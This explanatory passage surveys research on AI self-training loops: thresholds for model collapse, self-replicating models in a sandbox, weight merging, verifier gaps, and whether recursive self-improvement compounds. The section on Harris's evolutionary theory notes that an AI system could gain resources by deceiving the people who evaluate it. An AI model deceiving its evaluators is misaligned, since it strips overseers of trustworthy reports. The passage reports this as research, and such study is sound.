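A weak judge that accepts 60% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones gives s = 1.5. If Q is 0.8, then sQ is 1.2, and the share of right outputs settles at 0.2/0.5, or 40%. If Q is 0.6, then sQ is 0.9, and their share falls toward zero. In that case, a model that starts with 60% right outputs has 24% after three rounds and 2% after twenty.

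The threshold determines only whether right answers survive, so a model that passes it can still get worse. With Q = 0.8, a model that starts with 20% right answers rises to 40%, but one that starts at 60% falls to 40%. Even a perfect judge can't hold the share of right answers above Q, because retraining spoils some of the right outputs after the judge has accepted them.

If copying is perfect (Q = 1), the condition sQ > 1 becomes s > 1, which is the same as J > 0. Rad and colleagues derived this same boundary for GRPO, using an equation they compare to natural selection. Their equation has no term for copying losses, which is a reasonable simplification because reinforcement learning adjusts an existing model instead of building a new one from samples.

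But their conclusion that a noisy judge affects only the rate of learning depends on that simplification. With perfect copying, any judge with s above 1 eventually brings the share of right outputs to 100%. With Q = 0.8, a judge with s = 1.5 brings it to 40%, and one with s = 3 brings it to 70%.

### Adding real data

If 10% of each round consists of real examples, all of them right, and retraining doesn't spoil them, the next share of right outputs is 0.9 times the previous formula, plus 0.1. The table shows where this share settles for a judge with s = 1.5.

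| Copying fidelity (Q) | No real data | 1% real data | 10% real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 71% | 78% |
| 80% | 40% | 43% | 60% |
| 70% | 10% | 19% | 44% |
| 60% | 0% | 7% | 33% |
| 50% | 0% | 4% | 25% |

Without real data, correct outputs disappear when fidelity is below a threshold of 67%. Any steady supply of real data removes this threshold, because the share of correct outputs can no longer fall to zero. At 60% fidelity, replacing a tenth of each round's data with real data raises the eventual share from zero to about 33%. With only 1% real data, the share changes smoothly with fidelity, but still steeply near the old threshold.

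If the judge has no preference (s = 1), only copying losses and new supply remain. With a fraction g of real data, the share settles at

g / (1 − (1 − g)Q).

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, uses a formula of the same form for the share of words or facts that a loop retains. To test it, Le repeatedly trained OPT-125m on statements about 2,000 invented people and the cities they lived in. Le set the rate at which people moved between rounds, and measured the supply of facts and the copying fidelity in a loop where nobody moved. With these measurements, the formula predicted accuracy in the other loops to within about two percentage points on average for facts of medium or low frequency. It failed for the most frequent facts, which barely declined, and for models that kept their weights from one round to the next.

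The two-type model also treats Q as a constant, which Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue experiment contradicts. Training on answers that were 32% correct produced a network that was right about 20% of the time, which implies a Q of about 0.63. Training on only correct answers raised accuracy to roughly 40%, for a Q of about 0.4. Scattered wrong answers presumably did the network little harm, so removing them helped less than a constant Q would predict. The two-type model is therefore useful for showing how copying, judging and real data interact, but not for forecasting a particular model's accuracy.

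### Letting language models reproduce

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) treated whole models as the organisms. In one experiment, a population of 100 tiny models, initially with about 27,000 parameters each, reproduced inside a sandbox. Each model wrote a text that determined how its offspring would be trained, and random errors in the text served as mutations.

The first model produced 24 offspring, each of which had about a 5.5% chance of being an exact copy. This gives an average of about 1.3 exact copies per model, barely above the one that a population needs to avoid extinction. In the next three generations, only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce. Then two mutations that made copying more accurate spread through the population, and by generation 16 copying fidelity had reached 92%.

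Fidelity rose because accurate copiers left more working descendants. An earlier population, in which Hintze selected parents only for how few resources they used to replicate, died out. A mutant that barely trained its offspring filled 99 of the 100 parent slots for the next generation, and none of its offspring could reproduce. Ordinary self-training loops don't select for fidelity this way. Their Q depends on the training method and improves only if developers improve it.

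Hintze also followed single lineages for longer. One lineage had to play a simple game, catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, and selection produced perfect play within 107 steps. Another carried 100 general-knowledge questions and answers that had no effect on its survival. After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 entries had mutated and the model answered 84 questions correctly. One lineage of each kind is too few to estimate typical rates, but rare knowledge could decay in the same way in a self-training loop whose judge tests only some abilities.

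In another experiment, the models passed on their weights directly, with small random changes. Hintze started 100 populations at each of four mutation rates and ran them for up to 5,000 generations. Most of the populations at the highest rate died out, which he identifies as a mutational meltdown. Most mutations that had any effect damaged the models' ability to copy themselves, and this damage accumulated faster than selection could remove it.

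Twelve populations at the highest rate survived because they "froze": a mutation had switched off further mutation. Every later copy was exact, so they could neither decay nor improve. Natural populations can't freeze, because they reach the drift barrier first. Hintze then ran 80 more populations in which exact copies could not reproduce, and all 80 died out.

None of the populations became good at the block-catching game. Average accuracy among the working models started at 50% and stalled at 57% to 60% at every mutation rate. This experiment is weak evidence about ordinary retraining because training does not change a model's weights at random.

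The last experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, as the parent. Hintze trained a child model with the same design, starting from random weights, on 2 billion tokens of the parent's output. On seven benchmarks, the child's margin over chance was about a third of its parent's. Fidelity varied greatly between items. The child kept more of the facts that its parent was most confident about, and it matched its parent best on text resembling the parent's own samples. It almost perfectly reproduced one short text that was repeated many times in its training data.

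The overall figure is low partly because the child received so little training. The parent had learned from about 36 trillion tokens, about 18,000 times as many as the child. One curve fitted to the results levels off at about 41% of the parent's margin, but a straight line fits equally well, so the experiment can't show whether more training would close the gap. Most self-training loops avoid this problem because they continue from existing weights instead of starting from random ones.

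### Merging models as a form of sex

Recombination can rebuild a genotype that Muller's ratchet has destroyed. A rough equivalent for language models is merging, which usually means averaging the weights of two or more models that share an ancestor.

A single merge can work well. Gilestro trained three specialists from the same half-billion-parameter model, each on a different family of tasks. The merged model scored 65% overall, compared with 59% for the best specialist. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the scores were 87% and 81%. On harder tasks, however, the merged seven-billion-parameter model only equalled the best specialist, at 41%. The separate specialists scored 50% when each question was sent to the right one.

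Averaging the weights of parent models can fail because it weakens any skill that only one parent has. Fleeming Jenkin raised a similar objection to Darwin's theory in 1867, when many people thought that offspring blended their parents' traits. He argued that each cross would halve a rare advantage until it disappeared. This doesn't happen with genes because offspring inherit each one whole or not at all, so averaging weights is a poor match for genetic recombination.

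Gilestro then studied repeated merging over six generations. Three lineages started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, and each learned one new skill per generation while rehearsing its earlier ones. The table shows their average accuracy on all six skills at the end.

| Merging policy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 80% |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged model | 79% |
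| Always merge with an ancestor from three generations earlier | 66% |
| Always merge with another current lineage | 27% |

Lineages that had to merge with another kept pace with the unmerged lineages for three generations, but then their accuracy fell from 65% to 27%. Optional merging gave an early lead, but the unmerged lineages caught up because each eventually learned every skill on its own.

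Conflicting answer conventions explain some of the damage. One dataset used "yes" or "no" as answers and another used "1" or "2", and a merged model can't follow both conventions on the same question. In separate tests, merging models that had learned opposite conventions ruined performance on the questions where those conventions conflicted, but merging models trained for a long time on unrelated tasks did no harm.

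These conflicts do not explain when the collapse began. When Gilestro moved the two conflicting datasets to the last two generations, accuracy still collapsed from the fourth generation, before the lineages had reached either dataset. The cause could be the length of training or the number of skills each model held, which increased together. Lineages also refused merges more often with each generation, regardless of how much their partners could add. Gilestro had expected them to refuse when their partners could add little new, as a theory of recombination suggests.

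### Exact copies and old checkpoints

The analogy fails most clearly for copying, because developers can copy a model's weights exactly, whereas organisms risk mutations whenever they reproduce. Stored checkpoints also make Muller's ratchet reversible. If the fifth round of self-training produces a worse model than the fourth, developers can return to the fourth, provided they have a test from outside the loop that reveals the decline.

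Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, shows how much exact copies could matter if AI systems design their own successors. Without further assumptions, later systems need not be fitter than earlier ones. But Harris proves that the population's fitness converges to the highest level its members can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants are all identical to it. Fitness means the computing resources that people give to a system's descendants, so a system can also gain fitness by deceiving the people who evaluate it.

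Old weights can preserve knowledge that the training data have lost. In one of Le's loops, each round trained OPT-125m from its original pretrained weights, using only the previous round's output. After ten rounds, the training text still contained 59% of its original rare words, compared with the 33% expected from drift alone. Gilestro's lineages likewise did much better when merged with their own ancestors than with one another.

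Restarting from the original weights doesn't help with facts those weights never contained. In Le's invented world, with 30% real data and unchanging facts, restarting from the original weights gave an accuracy of 19%, while continuing from the latest weights gave 65%. However, continuing also preserved outdated facts. When 40% of the facts changed each round, continuing gave an accuracy of only 28%, and another 21% of answers named a city where the person used to live.

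Here the copying worked but the world had changed, and Le finds a better parallel in cultural evolution, the study of how knowledge and skills spread as people learn from one another. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, also prefer that comparison. They trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on their own output for ten generations and measured how systematically the models built complex expressions from simpler parts. Without a filter, this ability improved, then declined. Filtering tied to a task sustained it, but random filtering did not. Genetic drift gives no reason to expect the early improvement, but in theories of cultural transmission it can happen because learners make what they copy more regular.

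### Are the changes random?

Mutations occur without regard to what an organism needs, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights in directions that should increase its reward. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three populations that must adapt to a changed environment. The first relies on natural selection alone. Members of the second also learn and pass on what they have learned, while those of the third generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. If learning is effective enough, the second adapts faster than the first, and the third is the fastest. But if the third population evaluates its variants against the wrong target, generating more of them brings it to the wrong behaviour sooner.

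Changes that look purposeful may still behave like random mutations. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) examined records from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents modify agent code after a model has studied a failed task. Across 145 modifications, the new agent solved the task that had prompted the change 8.3% of the time and the old agent's other failed tasks 11.6% of the time, so there was no sign that the changes addressed the particular failure. In the main run, a typical change fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6.

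The agents still improved, and the best score in the main run reached 50%. Rong He simulated that run with changes that were neither good nor bad on average, keeping the system's rules for choosing which agents to modify further. The best simulated score was typically 51%, so selection among such changes could explain the result.

More targeted changes are possible, however. In a controlled test, Qwen3-4B was 20 percentage points more likely to fix a failure when it revised its own instructions after seeing that failure than after seeing a different one of the same kind. For a second model, the difference was only 7 points, which could have been chance. Both experiments involved edits to code or instructions, so they don't show how targeted the changes from ordinary weight training are.

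### Can lost answers return?

In the two-type model, a wrong output never becomes right. Rad and colleagues' equation has a similar limit, since reinforcement learning can't strengthen an answer whose probability is zero. But language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, and training on one question can restore the right answer to another question. If some wrong outputs turn into right ones each round, these corrections act like a supply of real data, and the sharp threshold disappears.

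Developers can also encourage a model to try answers it has almost stopped giving. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) analyses a model that trains on agreement among its own answers, with an extra term in the training objective that rewards exploration. For questions with ten options and 16 attempts each, the theory predicts that a weight of about 0.09 on this term prevents collapse, but that reversing an existing collapse takes about 0.24. Tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model broadly matched the theory. When the researchers gradually increased the weight, collapsed questions recovered close to the predicted weight. At weights between the two values, the outcome depended on the learning rate and on chance.

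Recovery is easiest when there are few possible answers. If a model has settled on a wrong answer to a question with ten options, switching to another option at random gives the right answer one time in nine, but a random change to a long, flawed proof will almost never repair it.

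## Does a loop on the right side of its threshold keep improving?

A loop on the right side of its threshold should improve in the next round, but later rounds can go several ways. The loop may improve once and then decline, as Zhang's unfiltered loop did after its first round of mathematics training. Its gains may shrink until it reaches a plateau, as the share of right outputs does in the two-type model. Or its gains may compound, because each better model is also better at producing its successor. Most self-training experiments so far have ended in a plateau or a decline, probably because a model can learn only a limited amount from a judge.

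### Learning what the judge knows

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* studies a loop with an imperfect judge in linear regression, where a model estimates the true coefficients θ from noisy data. The judge has its own estimate of θ, called c, and accepts a synthetic example if it is close enough to what c predicts. The judge's bias is the distance between c and θ.

The first model's coefficients have some random error because it learned from a limited number of real examples. The judge rejects the examples that fit c worst, which removes some of this error but also biases the model towards c. One round helps if it reduces the random error by more than it adds in bias.

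For a model with one coefficient and an unbiased judge, the expected squared error (in units of the noise in the data) changes from 1/n₀ to about

m²/n₀ + m/n.

Here n₀ is the number of real examples, n is the number of accepted synthetic ones, and m is a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller for a stricter judge. If m is 0.7, the loop needs about 1.4 accepted examples per real one to break even, and one round can remove only about half of the squared error, however many examples the loop generates. Even with a perfect judge, the loop therefore needs several rounds.

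After k rounds, the model's expected squared distance from the judge's estimate satisfies

E‖θ_k − c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) · E‖θ₀ − c‖² + sampling noise,

where ρ is below 1. The sampling noise disappears if the batches keep growing. The model therefore converges to what the judge believes, whether or not it is true. A stricter judge gets it there faster but does not change the destination. Without a judge, ρ is 1, so nothing pulls the model anywhere.

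Suppose the true value is 10, the judge's estimate is 11, and each round halves the gap between the model's estimate and the judge's.

| Round | Error of a model that starts at 4 | Error of a model that starts at 10.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Eventually | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first model passes the true value on its way to the judge's value, so stopping after three rounds would give the best result. Even without stopping there, it ends up far better than it started, while the second model gets worse from the first round. In the long run, the loop helps only if the judge is closer to the truth than the starting model was.

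The researchers simulated 60 rounds with a biased judge, increasing the batches from 100 to 5,500 examples, and the model converged to the judge's coefficients as predicted. They then tested an image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits. In each round, a judge trained on 60,000 real digits kept the most realistic tenth of the generator's output, so the generator learned about the real images indirectly, through the judge's selections. After 40 rounds, the generator's FID score (lower is better) was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000. Judges trained on fewer real digits led to an earlier plateau or a decline.

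A small language model that summarised news articles also improved for several rounds and then levelled off. These experiments match the theory only roughly, because the proof assumes a single correct set of coefficients, which has no obvious equivalent for language.

### When the solver catches up with the checker

When a model judges itself, the loop has no fixed point to converge to, because the judge changes too. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this case with two quantities. The solver's uncertainty is the average negative log-probability of the model's single answers. The verifier's uncertainty is the same average for the answers the model picks as the best of several. They use lower uncertainty as a measure of greater ability, and call the gap between the two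 uncertainties G.

The model trains on its selected answers, so Sun and colleagues assume that the gap drives all progress. The solver's uncertainty falls at a rate α(kG − b) and the verifier's at a rate β(kG − b), where k and b are constants fitted to the data. Subtracting one from the other gives

dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b).

If α is larger than β, the gap shrinks exponentially towards b/k, and progress slows as it shrinks. The solver's total gain is

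(G₀ − b/k) · α/(α − β),

where G₀ is the initial gap. If training improves selecting half as fast as it improves answering, the solver eventually gains twice the part of the gap that closes. At nine tenths as fast, it gains ten times that amount. If selecting improved at least as fast as answering, the gap would never close and there would be no plateau. The theory therefore assumes the plateau when it assumes that α is larger than β.

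In their experiments, the gap narrowed. Over ten passes of self-training, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on one set of mathematics problems and from 73.4% to 88.5% on the easier GSM8K. Exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty, but this only modestly supports these particular equations, since many curves that level off would fit ten points. Uncertainty also falls when a model becomes surer of wrong answers, and the accuracy figures come from problems the model trained on.

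Outside answers could raise the plateau, but only if they were better than the model's own. Sun and colleagues replaced some self-selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. On the harder problems, this raised final accuracy by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points for a small Llama model. On GSM8K, where both models reached almost 89% alone and DeepSeek-V3 scored 91%, the changes were +0.1 and −0.8 points. The timing of the outside answers (at the beginning, near the end or throughout) made little difference.

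### A perfect judge and shrinking gains

An exact judge removes the problem of bias, which makes compounding more likely. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested one on a task like the Flash Fill feature in spreadsheets. The model sees two examples of a text transformation, such as reformatting a date, and writes a short program that does the same to other texts. An interpreter then runs the program on further examples, a check that takes almost no compute and is never wrong. Strozzi trained Qwen3-4B on the programs it wrote that passed.

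Strozzi distinguishes two kinds of improvement. In amplification, training makes the model more likely to produce solutions that the starting model could already find with enough attempts. In compounding, the gains grow from round to round, or the model begins to solve tasks that the starting model could not solve even in a very large number of attempts.

Averaged over four independent training runs, the model's gains shrank from the first round to the second. The share of easy tasks that it solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On hard tasks, the gains were 5.1 and then 2.8 points. An earlier analysis of a single run had shown the gains on hard tasks growing instead, from 3.2 to 3.9 points.

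Giving both models more attempts reversed their order. The table shows the share of tasks solved at least once in one of the runs.

| Model | Attempts | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 8 | 46.0% | 38.0% |
| After two rounds | 8 | 53.0% | 46.0% |
| Before self-training | 64 | 68.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 64 | 61.5% | 52.5% |

With 64 attempts, the starting model beat the trained one in all four runs. Self-training had made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve, but it also lost some solutions it had found only rarely. Self-generated rewards cause the same sharpening, but here it happened even though the judge made no mistakes.

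Two rounds with one small model can't rule out that gains compound in other loops, especially as nothing in this one encouraged the model to try unusual programs. Strozzi cites ProRL as a counterexample, in which Liu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for much longer, with measures to keep the model exploring, and reported that it solved problems its starting version never had. But Strozzi warns that "never" often means "not in the sample". On some types of programming task, the model failed all of its first three to five tries but turned out to succeed 5% to 38% of the time.

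### How much does an unchanged model "improve"?

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured this sampling problem directly by repeatedly testing an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B in the same way as the trained models. Any gain or loss that copy showed had to be an artefact.

The untrained model answered 200 mathematics problems twice, each time giving what should have been its single most probable answer, and appeared to learn six problems and forget nine. Most of the changes came from servers processing requests in batches, which slightly alters the calculations. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time reduced these changes from 16 to 4.

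Claims about new abilities were even less reliable. A common method counts a problem as newly reachable if the original model failed every attempt and the trained model solves it at least once. The untrained model failed 25 competition problems in 128 attempts each, then solved seven of them in another 128 attempts each, which this method would count as a 28% expansion. Chance can easily explain this, because a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has about a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row. Requiring two successes still left an average false expansion of 5.8% over 110 comparisons.

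Xu and colleagues pooled eleven separate tests of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem, and checked statistically whether each problem's success rate had risen after training. This method found no false gains when they held back one of the eleven tests and treated its results as a trained model's.

They then examined 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Learning from a stronger outside model improved 8 to 11 of them per run. Three kinds of self-training improved zero to two, including one that used the true answers as its filter. This result agrees with Strozzi's on a different task. But for the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved, the numbers were too small to distinguish the methods.

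The model also got worse at some problems while its average score rose. On 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, self-training with true answers raised accuracy by 5.6 points. In the same run, the model's success rate on 106 problems fell from at least 50% to below 41%. Self-training with majority voting produced 88 such drops, whereas the untrained model typically showed eight by chance. Xu and colleagues chose problems near the border between solved and unsolved, so such drops would be rarer in an ordinary test.

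Whether average accuracy rises or falls can depend on the random seed. Three runs of majority-vote training on part of this set, which differed only in seed, changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. All the self-training runs lasted only three rounds and adjusted a small set of added parameters, so longer training might do better.

### Gains that stay on the training questions

Xu and colleagues ran their main comparisons on problems the models had not trained on. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to test on the training problems instead. In that study, models that interpret images wrote four answers to each question, a Gemini model scored the answers, and training favoured the highest-scoring answer over the lowest.

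On MathVista, a set of math questions with pictures, one model gained 9.6 points on the training questions and 8.0 points on questions it had not seen. Lin then applied the same method to MMMU, which covers 30 university subjects, using three models and two judges. Across the six combinations, accuracy rose by an average of 3.52 points on the training questions but fell by an average of 1.42 points on 200 questions kept out of training. A developer who tested only on the training questions would have missed this drop, which Lin calls "silent negative transfer".

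The fall is uncertain because it amounts to only about three questions in 200, and two of the six combinations improved. The lack of an overall gain is clearer, and bad judging explains only part of it. When Lin used the true solutions to rank the answers instead, the models gained 6.67 points on the training questions but only 0.80 on the new ones, so most of what they could learn from the training questions did not apply to others.

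Lin separates these two problems by comparing the directions in which training moves a model's parameters. Fidelity, F, is the cosine of the angle between the update the judge produces and the update that true answers would produce. Transferability, T, is the cosine of the angle between that correct update and the one that would help on new questions. If

arccos F + arccos T < 90°,

then a small enough update from the judge must also help on new questions, at least by the measure that training optimises. On MathVista, F was 0.76 and T was 0.78. The two angles add up to about 79°, so the condition holds. In one of the MMMU combinations, F was 0.38 and T was 0.31, and the angles add up to about 140°. A sum above 90° does not prove harm, but in this case the judge's update did point slightly away from the one that would help.

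When Lin kept only the pairs in which the judge was confident that the preferred answer was right, fidelity improved and the average change on new questions rose from −1.42 to +0.98 points. Checking the condition requires true answers to both sets of questions, so a developer can use it to diagnose a loop but not to run one without labels.

### The threshold for compounding

Besides self-training, AI systems contribute to their successors by writing code, designing experiments and analysing results, which can lead to better judges, data and training methods. Gains from research as a whole could therefore compound even if each self-training loop levels off.

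Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a threshold for this larger feedback. Let x be AI's capability at research, measured by how cheaply it completes a fixed set of tasks. The speed of progress is

dx/dt = r · f(x) · e^Φ.

The baseline r reflects people and computing power. The factor f(x) falls as the easier discoveries run out. Φ represents how much AI helps research, and it depends on capability at an earlier time, t − τ, because improvements take time to reach researchers' tools.

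An extra unit of capability has two opposite effects on the logarithm of research productivity. It adds χa, where a is the potential boost from better AI and χ is the share of it that survives testing, review and integration into the next system. It subtracts h, the amount by which further progress becomes harder. (Burtsev writes σ for h.)

Now suppose a lucky discovery puts capability slightly ahead of its expected path, by an amount ξ. If progress is currently moving at speed v, the lead changes according to

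dξ/dt = −v·h·ξ(t) + v·χa·ξ(t − τ).

The first term shrinks the lead because research is harder further ahead. The second enlarges it because better AI speeds up later work. The lead grows if χa is greater than h, which gives the condition

R = χa / h > 1.

R plays the same role for improvements as b does for errors in Orgel's recursion. If a unit of capability raises research productivity by 10% but makes the next unit 15% harder to gain, R is about 0.7, so the effects of a discovery fade.

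The speed v multiplies both terms, so it cancels out of the condition. Hiring more researchers or buying more computers speeds up progress without changing R, unless it also changes the feedback or the difficulty. Fast progress is therefore not evidence of compounding. Feedback can also help without compounding. In one of Burtsev's simulations, AI's help brought a milestone forward from 24 years to about 21, even though R stayed below 1 throughout.

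When R is above 1, the delay limits the lead's growth to a factor of at most R per period τ. Just above the threshold, growth may be too slow to notice. Growth may also be temporary. If a research approach has a natural limit, h rises without bound as capability nears that limit, and R eventually drops below 1 and stays there until someone finds a new approach.

Several laboratories can pass the threshold together even if none passes it alone. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. The combined R is 1.1.

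The derivation reduces capability to one number and assumes that χ, a and h change slowly. Burtsev had no direct measurements of any of them, so the dates in the simulations are illustrations, not forecasts.

### Where AI research stands

The closest thing to a measurement comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which derives a similar condition from economic models of innovation. It multiplies three responses: how much algorithms improve with extra research effort, how much AI's capabilities improve with better algorithms, and how much research effort increases with better AI. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1.

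Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate that acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest a figure of about 9% since coding agents arrived. That puts AI research below the threshold, but they call the calculation rough and say the figure has been rising. They also warn that AI progress could accelerate in the narrow skills that improve algorithms but not in most other work.

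More recent evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the same index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers.

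A doubled pace does not show that R is above 1, since weaker feedback can also speed up research. The difficulty of further progress matters as much as the speed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. If that is right, h is fairly small, and AI research may be closer to the threshold than the 9% figure suggests. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).
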